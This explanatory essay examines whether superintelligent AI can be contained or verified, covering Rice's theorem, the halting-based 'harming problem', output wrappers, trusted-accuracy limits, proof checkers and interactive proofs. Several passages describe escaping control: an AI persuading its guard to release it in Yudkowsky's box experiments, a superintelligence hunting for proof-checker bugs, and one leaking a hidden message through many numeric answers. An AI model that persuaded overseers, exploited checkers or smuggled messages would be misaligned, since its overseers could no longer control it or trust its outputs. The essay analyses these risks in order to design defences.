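Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that the halting problem is one of a huge class of undecidable problems. His theorem is about semantic properties, which depend only on which inputs a program halts on and what it outputs for them. Printing 7 when the input is 0 is a semantic property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not, because a programmer can add useless lines without changing any output. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does.

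Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no always-halting program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting:

1. Suppose a program R correctly tells whether any given program has a certain non-trivial semantic property.
2. Let N be a program that never halts on any input, and suppose that N lacks the property. (If N has it, use the opposite property, which R can also test for if one swaps its answers.)
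3. Because the property is non-trivial, some program Y has it.
4. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, write a new program W. It first runs T on I and ignores the result. It then runs Y on whatever input W itself received.
5. If T halts on I, W gives the same outputs as Y, so W has the property. If T runs forever, W never reaches Y. It then behaves exactly like N, so it lacks the property.
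6. R's answer about W therefore reveals whether T halts on I. No program can do this for every T and I, so R does not exist.

One example from Alfonseca and colleagues is whether a program accepts exactly one input. A company might want to know this about its password checker, since a second accepted input would be a back door. No program can determine this for every possible password checker. But the company can write a checker that compares the typed input with the stored password one character at a time, and anyone who reads it can see that it accepts only that password.

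### A program that halts and then does harm

Alfonseca and colleagues prove their main result directly from the halting theorem, without using Rice's theorem. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that returns "true" if running the program R on the input D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise. D is the state of the world as the machine receives it. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks R if Harm returns "true" and otherwise lets it run. They infer that Harm has to simulate R in isolation, because computing the answer must not hurt anyone, but their proof doesn't depend on this inference.

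The proof uses a program called HaltHarm. Given a program T and an input I, HaltHarm runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world.

1. Suppose Harm always halts with the right answer.
2. Given any T and I, ask Harm whether HaltHarm will harm humans if its input is the pair (T, I).
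3. HaltHarm reaches HarmHumans() only if T halts on I. So Harm returns "true" if T halts on I and "false" if it doesn't.
4. Harm therefore decides the halting problem, which is impossible.

This is their Theorem 1, which states that the harming problem is undecidable. The proof does not depend on HarmHumans() being harmful. If the function played a tune instead, the same proof would show that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever play the tune.

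### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

Theorem 1 is about a checker that has to judge every program. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2. They assume that the superintelligence's program can simulate a universal Turing machine, so it can run any other program. They also assume that its input can include anything a universal machine can take as input, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans, like HarmHumans(). They infer Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable.

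The corollary needs more than Assumption 2 provides. Suppose a machine runs any program it receives and prints the result on a screen. Its programming language includes a command that opens a gas valve, but the machine's own code never uses that command, and the programs it simulates have no access to it. This machine meets all three parts of the assumption, yet it will never open the valve, and anyone who reads its code can prove this. The corollary requires a machine that might run an arbitrary program and do harm depending on whether that program halts. A superintelligence that obeyed the instruction "run this program, and open the valve if it halts" would be as hard to judge as HaltHarm.

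*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar leap when it argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. A powerful programming language lets people write unpredictable programs, but not every program written in it is unpredictable.

Alfonseca and colleagues also say that, at best, a checker for harm would have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. That is true of any checker that must answer "harmful" or "harmless" for every program, but its errors can all be harmless programs that it labels harmful. For example, a checker could block every program unless it finds a proof that the program is harmless. If its definition of harm were correct, it would never approve a harmful program, though it would block some harmless ones. It would not meet their definition of containment, which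 requires a control strategy to let harmless programs run, but people might gladly accept losing some harmless programs.

### Verifying the program that people build

The main reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. It points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

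CSER accepts that a system that ran arbitrary programs as subroutines would raise the difficulty Alfonseca and colleagues describe. But designers could build a system that does not run such programs, and the problems people want solved do not require it to. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, because they have reasons for choosing which procedures to follow.

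Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They write that formal verification, proving that a program meets a precise specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors, take the state of the world as its input, and run on code in a general-purpose language. They think people could not avoid these features if they wanted help with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

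But a program can be verified even if it is written in a general-purpose language such as C and accepts a huge range of inputs. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification whatever input it receives from the programs running on it. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

Alfonseca and colleagues also suggest that a superintelligence would be harder to judge than a busy beaver candidate because it would have many more states. But the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a program is to judge. Nobody has been able to prove whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts, while the developers of seL4, a much larger operating system kernel, designed it so that they could prove things about it.

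CSER's distinction between arbitrary and particular programs does not fully answer the argument, because some particular programs also cannot be verified from standard axioms. For example, a program might run HarmHumans() if it finds a contradiction in the ZFC axioms. If ZFC is consistent, the program is harmless, but ZFC cannot prove that it is. People therefore cannot count on being able to verify an existing system, so they have to design systems with verification in mind.

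CSER says that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That seems a little optimistic, since nobody designed Antihydra to be difficult, and researchers came across it while going through the six-state machines. Modern AI systems are also very different from seL4, because training sets the billions of numbers that determine what they do, and nobody chooses those numbers to make a proof possible. CSER warns that complex AI programs may have consequences that are hard to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

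People already run billions of programs without any proof of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, yet everyone is confident it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but say computability theory cannot answer this question.

### Properties that Rice's theorem does not cover

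Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that we may also be unable to tell when superintelligent machines have arrived. They describe the theorem as covering every property that some programs have and others lack, but it covers only semantic properties, which concern what a program computes. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) shows that their description is too broad. Some Turing machines have exactly five states and others don't, and a program can tell which do by counting the states.

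Fox, a physicist, argues that the properties people want from AI are probably not semantic, meaning that they depend on more than a machine's outputs. ChatGPT would have seemed less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, even with the same answers. A moral machine also has to decide quickly. Fox imagines a self-driving bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. And a contained machine must not leak secrets while it works. Two machines might always give the same outputs, but if one of them first writes a secret to its memory and then erases it, anyone watching that memory could read the secret.

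Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot show that these properties are undecidable, but leaves open whether they are. He still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of five experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations. In three of them, Yudkowsky persuaded the person guarding him to let him out. These results are evidence that containment is difficult to achieve, but not that no program can decide which machines are contained.

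A variation on HaltHarm provides a better reason to expect undecidability. Theorem 1 doesn't require harm to be a semantic property, and a similar proof works even if a moral machine has to be fast:

1. Given T and I, write a program that responds to an input of n symbols by running T on I for at most n steps.
2. If T has halted by then, the program does something harmful. Otherwise it does something harmless.
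3. The program always finishes in reasonable time. If T never halts on I, the program is harmless on every input. If T halts after k steps, the program does harm on every input of k symbols or more.
4. So anything that could tell, for every program, whether it is both fast and harmless would decide the halting problem.

For example, if T halts on I after exactly a million steps, testing every input of up to 999,999 symbols would reveal nothing wrong. The proof also covers containment when the harmful act is printing a secret, provided the program runs T in a code in which the secret cannot appear by accident.

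Fox is therefore right that Rice's theorem does not apply to such properties, but they can still be undecidable. The proof relies on the machine having more time for longer inputs. A machine that must always respond within one second can read only a limited amount of its input, so the proof does not apply to it.

### Systems that always halt

Limits on running time and input length can make safety decidable, at least in theory. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose using components with proven properties to build AI systems that always halt. They assume that people have already written a "judge", a program that takes an input and the AI's output and approves or rejects the output. By Rice's theorem, no program can tell for every AI whether the judge would approve all its outputs. But if an AI always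 halts and its input is always L bits long, a program can run it on all 2^L possible inputs and have the judge check each output. Many neural networks meet these conditions because they perform a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, on an input of fixed size.

In practice, nobody could complete such a check for most systems. An input of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible values, or about 7 × 10^240, far more than Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations. Every real computer has a finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but a memory of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for something closer to 2^80.

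Guaranteed halting is not enough to make a system's other properties decidable, although they write that it is. The fast program built from T and I always halts, yet no general method can tell whether programs of that kind are harmless. For such properties to be decidable, the length of the input must be limited too.

Melo and colleagues' less demanding proposal is to judge each output when the AI produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fixed output that the judge is known to approve. The judge therefore approves everything the combined system returns, whatever the AI computes. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. They also note that the same technique, with the opposite judge, would produce a provably misaligned system.

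A system built on a language model can easily lose the guarantee of halting. The model generates one word or part of a word at a time until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so the surrounding software stops it after a fixed number of steps. In an AI agent, however, another program calls the model repeatedly, and this outer program may run forever even though each call ends. Limiting the total number of steps across all calls restores the guarantee.

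Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the AI an objective in which the cost of continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is a much weaker safeguard than a step counter outside the AI, which works whatever objective the AI pursues. The built-in objective works only if the AI really pursues it, and they have shown that no general method can verify that it does.

### A number from 0 to 10

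A very simple program can put provable limits on the output of any other program. Engineers call this sort of program a wrapper, because it runs the other program inside it. For example:

1. Run the inner program for at most a billion steps, then stop it.
2. If it has printed a single whole number from 0 to 10, return that number.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

The wrapper always halts, because it stops the inner program after a billion steps, and it can return only whole numbers from 0 to 10. This proof holds for any inner program, whether a calculator or a superintelligence. It doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which rules out a test that works for all programs, not a proof about programs wrapped this way.

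The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the inner program can affect the world only through the number. If a superintelligence could rewrite the wrapper or connect to the internet, the proof would no longer apply to the real system.

Even if the assumption holds, the wrapper doesn't control what people do with the number. Suppose a doctor asks how many milligrams of a drug to give a patient, and 8 milligrams would be fatal. The wrapper will still return 8. The same output would be correct and harmless if someone had asked how many planets orbit the Sun. Narrowing the range to 0–5 would protect this patient, but another patient might need 8 milligrams of a different drug to survive.

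So whether an output is harmful depends on the question, the output and what happens afterwards. To rule out harm in advance, someone would have to know which result is dangerous for this patient, and a doctor who knew that might not need to ask the question. The halting problem doesn't cause this difficulty, because the computation always ends and has only eleven possible results.

The limit also applies only to a single answer. A thousand answers can spell out any message of about 430 characters, so a superintelligence could send a paragraph of instructions to users who kept asking it for numbers. A designer who wants to limit the whole conversation must also limit the number of questions.

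### Accurate, trusted and human-level

People might instead want a guarantee that a system's answers are true. Rina Panigrahy, of Google Research, and Vatsal Sharan, of the University of Southern California, proved that such a guarantee limits what the system can do. They published the main theorem first in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) and then, with different terms, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026). In both versions, the system can answer a question or say "don't know".

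| 2025 term | 2026 term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accurate | The system never gives a wrong answer |
| Trusted | Trusted by a group | People assume that the system never gives a wrong answer |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | Human-level reasoning | The system has some chance of solving every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution |

The theorem is that no system can have all three properties. To see why, suppose A is an accurate system for questions about whether programs halt. In the simplest case, A always halts and doesn't use randomness. Let G be a program that runs A on the question of whether G halts. If A outputs "yes", G loops forever. If A outputs anything else, G halts.

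1. If A answered "yes", G would loop forever, and A would be wrong. A is accurate, so it does not answer "yes".
2. G therefore stops. This means that "no" would also be wrong, so A must say "don't know".
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts. They have solved an instance that A cannot solve.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. In that version, the program examines a written record of A's calculations instead of running A.

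Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version of the theorem with a time limit. For any number of steps, such as a trillion, there is a program that does not halt within that limit, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines. A cannot tell them so unless it runs for almost a trillion steps itself. The 2026 version of the paper extends the main theorem to other semantic properties, including whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state, provided that A always halts and doesn't enter such states itself.

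Requiring less than perfect accuracy does not avoid the problem. Suppose A uses randomness and only has to be roughly calibrated. For example, if it outputs "halts" 60% of the time for a program, that program's chance of halting must be between 35% and 85%. If A itself always halts, there is still a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but for which A always outputs "don't know".

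People can solve these instances because they trust A, not because they reason better than it does. Their argument shows that G halts if A is accurate, and a system that could print whole sentences could print that statement too. If A is not accurate, it might answer "yes", and G would then run forever. A similar reply applies to Lucas's argument, but Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from his and do not claim that human reasoning is superior. If G's behavior depended on a human expert's answer instead of A's, the expert would be in the same position. As with halting testers, another system could give the right answer about G, but a different program would defeat that system.

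The 2026 terms are better because the 2025 version's title could suggest that safe AGI is impossible. By the 2025 definition, a system that truthfully explained how to make a nerve agent would be safe, while one that made a single mistake about a chess position would not. Panigrahy and Sharan say in both versions that systems might still meet looser definitions that are useful in practice.

The definitions are very strict even with the new terms. If A said "don't know" about G but correctly answered every other question it was ever asked, it would still not count as having human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their theorem is about the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might in practice be asked about programs that call them. A programmer might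 ask a coding assistant to check software that uses the same assistant. But ordinary software isn't designed to do the opposite of what the assistant predicts, so the theorem doesn't show that the assistant would fail to check it.

The theorem also provides a small guarantee. Anyone who knows that A is accurate knows that it will never answer "yes" when asked whether G halts, even if they know nothing about how A works or how intelligent it is.

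## Can an unforeseen answer be checked once it exists?

People who can neither predict a superintelligence's answer nor prove beforehand that it will be right may still be able to check it afterwards. Checking can take far less work than finding. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed the American Mathematical Society that

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The number on the left is 2^67 − 1. Édouard Lucas had proved in 1876 that it is not prime, but his method did not reveal the factors, and Cole said finding them took him "three years of Sundays". Anyone can confirm the result by long multiplication, which takes 108 single-digit products and some addition. Finding the smaller factor by trying every prime number in turn would take more than ten million divisions.

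The gap between finding factors and checking them is wider for larger numbers. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, using about 2,700 years of processor time. A laptop can check the two factors by multiplying them in well under a second, whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a superintelligence.

The factors are a certificate, as is a finished colouring of a map. Some unsolved problems have solutions that are just as easy to check. The research organisation Epoch AI collects such problems, and its *Open Problems* explains that a program written for each one can check any proposed solution.

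No collection of coloured maps could confirm the four-colour theorem, because it covers infinitely many maps. People need a proof to check a claim like that, and readers can miss mistakes in proofs. Kempe's false proof stood for 11 years. *The colorful life of the four-color theorem* (2013) recounts that another false proof, which Peter Guthrie Tait published in 1880, also stood for 11 years.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

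With a proof assistant, a program does the reading:

1. Someone writes the statement in a formal language, along with definitions of the terms in it.
2. They write a proof, usually with help from search programs that fill in routine steps.
3. The assistant expands the proof into elementary steps, each of which applies one of a fixed list of rules.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step and confirms that together they prove the original statement.

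Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even, where a number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof starts with two even numbers, k + k and m + m, and rewrites their sum as (k + m) + (k + m). Most people can see at once that the two expressions are equal. The kernel needs a chain of small rearrangements, each of which swaps two terms or moves a pair of brackets, and a search program usually finds the chain. If a bug in the search program produces a faulty chain, the kernel will reject it.

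So people have to trust the kernel, but not the proof's author or the search programs. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is only about 400 lines long, though those of Lean and Rocq are much longer. People can also run a proof through several separately written kernels, as they did with Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP. The computer could also make an error, but the same error is unlikely to happen on several machines.

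People also have to read the formal statement, because the kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. Someone who forgets this may state and prove the wrong theorem, and the kernel will accept the proof.

A superintelligence might also search for bugs in the checker, which mathematicians have no reason to do. The organisation that develops Lean has written a program called Comparator to guard against attempts to cheat. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the statement and accepts only submissions that prove exactly that statement, use only permitted axioms and pass the kernel's check. One still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which it runs. Epoch AI's *Announcing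 FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that Lean surely contains bugs but that wrongly accepted proofs should be exceedingly rare. That judgement concerns current AI systems, and a more capable one might be better at finding the bugs.

Melo and colleagues' proposal to check each output needs a judge that someone has already written. For formal mathematics, people have one.

### A proof that nobody could survey

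Relying on a program to check mathematics worried some people long before proof assistants were common. Thomas Tymoczko's objection to the four-colour proof comes from a 1979 paper, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He held that mathematicians normally expect a proof to be surveyable, which means that a person can go through it from beginning to end and check it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

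1. Mathematicians accept that Appel and Haken proved the theorem.
2. Nobody has surveyed the whole proof, because the tests that show the patterns to be reducible took place inside computers.
3. So mathematicians accept the theorem partly because they believe that the computers worked properly.
4. The evidence for that belief is empirical. It comes from physics, engineering and experience with computers.
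5. So mathematicians know the four-colour theorem partly by experiment, and accepting it changes what counts as a proof.

Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves so many results that his colleagues begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was the same kind of step, except that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

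Ted Swart, who had been close to his own proof of the theorem, replied in 1980 that long proofs done by hand are less reliable than those done by computer, because people get tired and make slips, whereas a computer running a correct program rarely makes mistakes. He suggested the word "agnogram" for a statement that mathematicians have verified as well as they can, but without the assurance they attach to a theorem. On this view, how thoroughly people have verified a result matters more than whether they used a computer. His argument was supported in 1981, when Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found an error in the discharging part of Appel and Haken's proof, which they had done by hand. They published a correction in 1989.

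Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, agreed with Tymoczko that the proof depends on empirical beliefs but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions implement it correctly, that the person or machine followed them, and that the reported result is the one obtained. This applies to Cole's multiplication, even for someone who repeats it with a pencil. If they are right, mathematics was partly empirical long before 1976.

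The philosopher Tyler Burge gave a different argument against the conclusion in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguished what a person needs to know something from what justifies the belief. A mathematician reading a long proof has to remember the early lines, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of the proof's premises. Burge argued that people are similarly entitled to accept what an apparently rational source tells them, unless they have reason to doubt it, and that this can extend to computers. Someone could then know the four-colour theorem without empirical justification.

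Burge's entitlement to believe what others say disappears when there is a reason for doubt, and a superintelligence that might want to mislead people gives them such a reason. Accepting its word alone would be much like accepting "Simon says" as a proof. But if it supplies a formal proof, people can rely on a proof checker instead of the superintelligence's reputation.

### What Gonthier's proof settled

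Georges Gonthier, working partly with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq (now Rocq) in 2005. He followed Robertson and colleagues' version, which uses 633 patterns. He wrote the reducibility test as a program inside Coq and proved that any pattern the program accepts is reducible. Coq then ran the program on all 633 patterns. He also formalised the discharging and the geometry of maps, so the proof of about 60,000 lines ends in a statement about maps in the plane.

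This meant that readers no longer had to trust programs written for this one theorem, or thousands of checks done by hand. They still have to trust a computer, so Tymoczko's philosophical question remains, but now they are trusting a general-purpose checker that many other people have used and examined.

The formal proof did not explain why four colours are enough. Before Gonthier began, Appel (1998), in *Appel on 4CT proof*, had described the intuition that made him confident. Reducible patterns seem common among those with none of Heesch's three features. A large map must have positive charge in many places, so a reducible pattern must appear at one of them. Almost any sensible discharging rules should therefore work. If so, a mistake in one published list would not cast doubt on the theorem.

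Appel found it "totally maddening" that nobody understood reducibility well enough to prove this in general, so computers had to test the patterns one at a time. He compared it to proving that the Netherlands would flood without its dikes by measuring the water pressure at ten particular spots. Gonthier's proof makes the individual checks certain, but it still works by checking the patterns one at a time. *The colorful life of the four-color theorem* points out that there is no particular reason to think there is a proof people could follow unaided.

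### Questioning a prover who might lie

A kernel reads the whole proof, so it cannot check a proof that is too long to write down. Complexity theorists have found that a checker who asks questions can sometimes verify a claim while reading far less.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time exchanges messages with a prover who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier chooses some questions at random. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a very small chance of convincing it of a false one.

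The main technique, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and colleagues developed in 1989, turns a claim into one about a sum. Take the formula f(x, y) = x + y + xy, and suppose that the prover claims that its values add up to 5 when x and y are each 0 or 1:

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x unspecified, and sends the result, 3x + 1. The verifier checks that x = 0 and x = 1 give 1 + 4 = 5.
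2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10. Since 3x + 1 is then 31, the prover has to show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 31.
3. The prover sends f(10, y) = 11y + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 21 = 31, then picks a random number for y, say 7, which gives 87.
4. The verifier works out f(10, 7) directly. It is 10 + 7 + 70 = 87, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed that the sum was 6 would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 4x + 1, which matches the true formula only when x is 0. If the verifier picks 10, the prover has to defend a sum of 41 when the real one is 31, and will almost certainly fail the direct calculation at the end.

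In this example, the verifier could have just added the four numbers. But with 100 variables, there would be 2^100 values to add, while the exchange would take only 100 rounds. If no variable is raised to a power above 1 and the verifier picks at random from a trillion numbers each round, the probability that the verifier will accept a false sum is at most 1 in 10 billion.

Logical formulas can be turned into arithmetic, so a prover can use this method to convince someone that a map has no three-colouring. Nobody knows a short certificate for that in general. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the technique to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve using memory of at most a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. No interactive proof of this kind can go beyond PSPACE. Together, these two results are written as IP = PSPACE. Deciding who can win from a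 given Hex position is a problem in PSPACE, so a superintelligence could convince people that Red can win without their exploring the possible games.

With two provers the verifier can do much more. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and four colleagues announced a proof that MIP* = RE. RE is the class of semi-decidable problems, and MIP* refers to proofs in which a verifier questions provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles. Measurements on these particles match in ways that no plan agreed in advance could reproduce, and the verifier can use this to force the provers to do complicated calculations and report them honestly. A verifier can therefore check any true claim that a program halts, in a time that depends on the program's length, not on how long it runs. So in theory someone could become convinced that a six-state machine halts even if it runs for far more than 10^120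 steps.

The conditions are extremely idealised. The provers may have to run the program until it halts, and no computable function of the program's length limits how long that takes. They may also need an unlimited number of perfectly controlled entangled particles. The verifier must be sure the provers cannot communicate, which would be hard to guarantee with two copies of a superintelligence. Even IP = PSPACE allows the prover exponential time. In both cases the provers must be unable to predict the random questions, so a record of the exchange proves nothing to somebody who suspects the provers knew them beforehand.

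### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

People already have to check mathematics from AI systems whose output they cannot predict. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems have known solutions. Research problems are harder to mark. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems of their own. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten in the organisers' trials, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI then submitted attempts from a newer model and thought at least six were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of them.

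Epoch AI avoids this difficulty by requiring formal proofs. Its FrontierMath Erdős test consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. An AI has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without internet access, within 72 hours and for at most $300.

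Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
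| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

The individual solutions were cheap, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, because most failed. Comparator could sort the proofs from the failures, so nobody needed to predict which attempts would succeed.

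Requiring a proof in Lean also makes the test harder. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page written proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures. OpenAI published many of these solutions in a single release.

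### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, generated by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

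Fewer than half of the main results have Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, about 34%, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42%. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs, which may explain part of the difference.

For the rest, readers have only the written arguments, and OpenAI warned that some might have problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), notes that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised fourteen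 other manuscripts.

There is no independent verdict on the whole collection. A group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study advised OpenAI on the release but stressed that their advice did not validate the results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack Lean proofs.

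Some manuscripts are also very hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. She also asked ChatGPT about the collection, and it called at least one of the prominent results a hallucination. This is little evidence for or against the result, since a chatbot's opinion of a proof is also unchecked.

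### Surprising results and surprising methods

Many of the results surprised experts. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University had imagined that someone might slightly widen the region in which Riemann's zeta function is known to have no zeros. That region gets thinner as one moves up the plane, but OpenAI's manuscript claims a zero-free strip that never narrows. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a post in which Kontorovich wrote that the result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal".

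On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture, long assumed true by researchers, that every algorithm for certain NP-complete problems needs exponentially many steps. OpenAI released the argument so that experts could examine it. If the argument holds up, it removes an assumed but unproven limit on what a superintelligence could compute quickly, but it does not show that P = NP.

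The evidence that the methods were unexpected is weaker. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families of results, so it is hard to tell how the model found the others. In at least one case, people had already worked out part of the approach. This was soficity, which concerns whether finite permutations can approximate every infinite group. OpenAI seemed to ignore two recent papers by mathematicians in its first press release about this work. One specialist, Fournier-Facio, told Scientific American that these papers show people had not reached a stalemate. He added that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in their own paper to credit the ideas.

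Some of the questions may also have been unforeseen. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not reply when asked about this.

### What checking leaves out

Some true statements, such as the googolplex sentence S, have no proof in Peano arithmetic short enough to check, and others have no proof from the standard axioms at all. No interactive proof system, even one with entangled provers, lets a verifier check every true claim that a program runs forever, because the set of such claims is not semi-decidable. A superintelligence might correctly report that Antihydra never halts and have no way of convincing anyone.

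A checked proof establishes the formal statement, but not the argument in an accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to translate it into Lean, ChatGPT produced a correct proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original proof was sound.

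They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For example, one estimate in the paper bounds a solution using four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean version needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

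Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No general method can resolve them all, but an expert can still read a single formal statement and confirm that it means what people think it means.

A dispute over another OpenAI announcement shows why that reading matters. On 26 October the company also said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of a Millennium Prize problem in mathematical physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, who later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, points out that the official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory, and argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. If so, Lean could correctly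 accept the proof even though it does not solve that part of the prize problem.

For questions about the physical world, the statement also contains assumptions that no kernel can check. A superintelligence might design a bridge and supply a formal proof that it will carry a 40-tonne lorry. The proof would have to assume a figure for the strength of the steel, and someone would still have to test the steel to confirm that figure.
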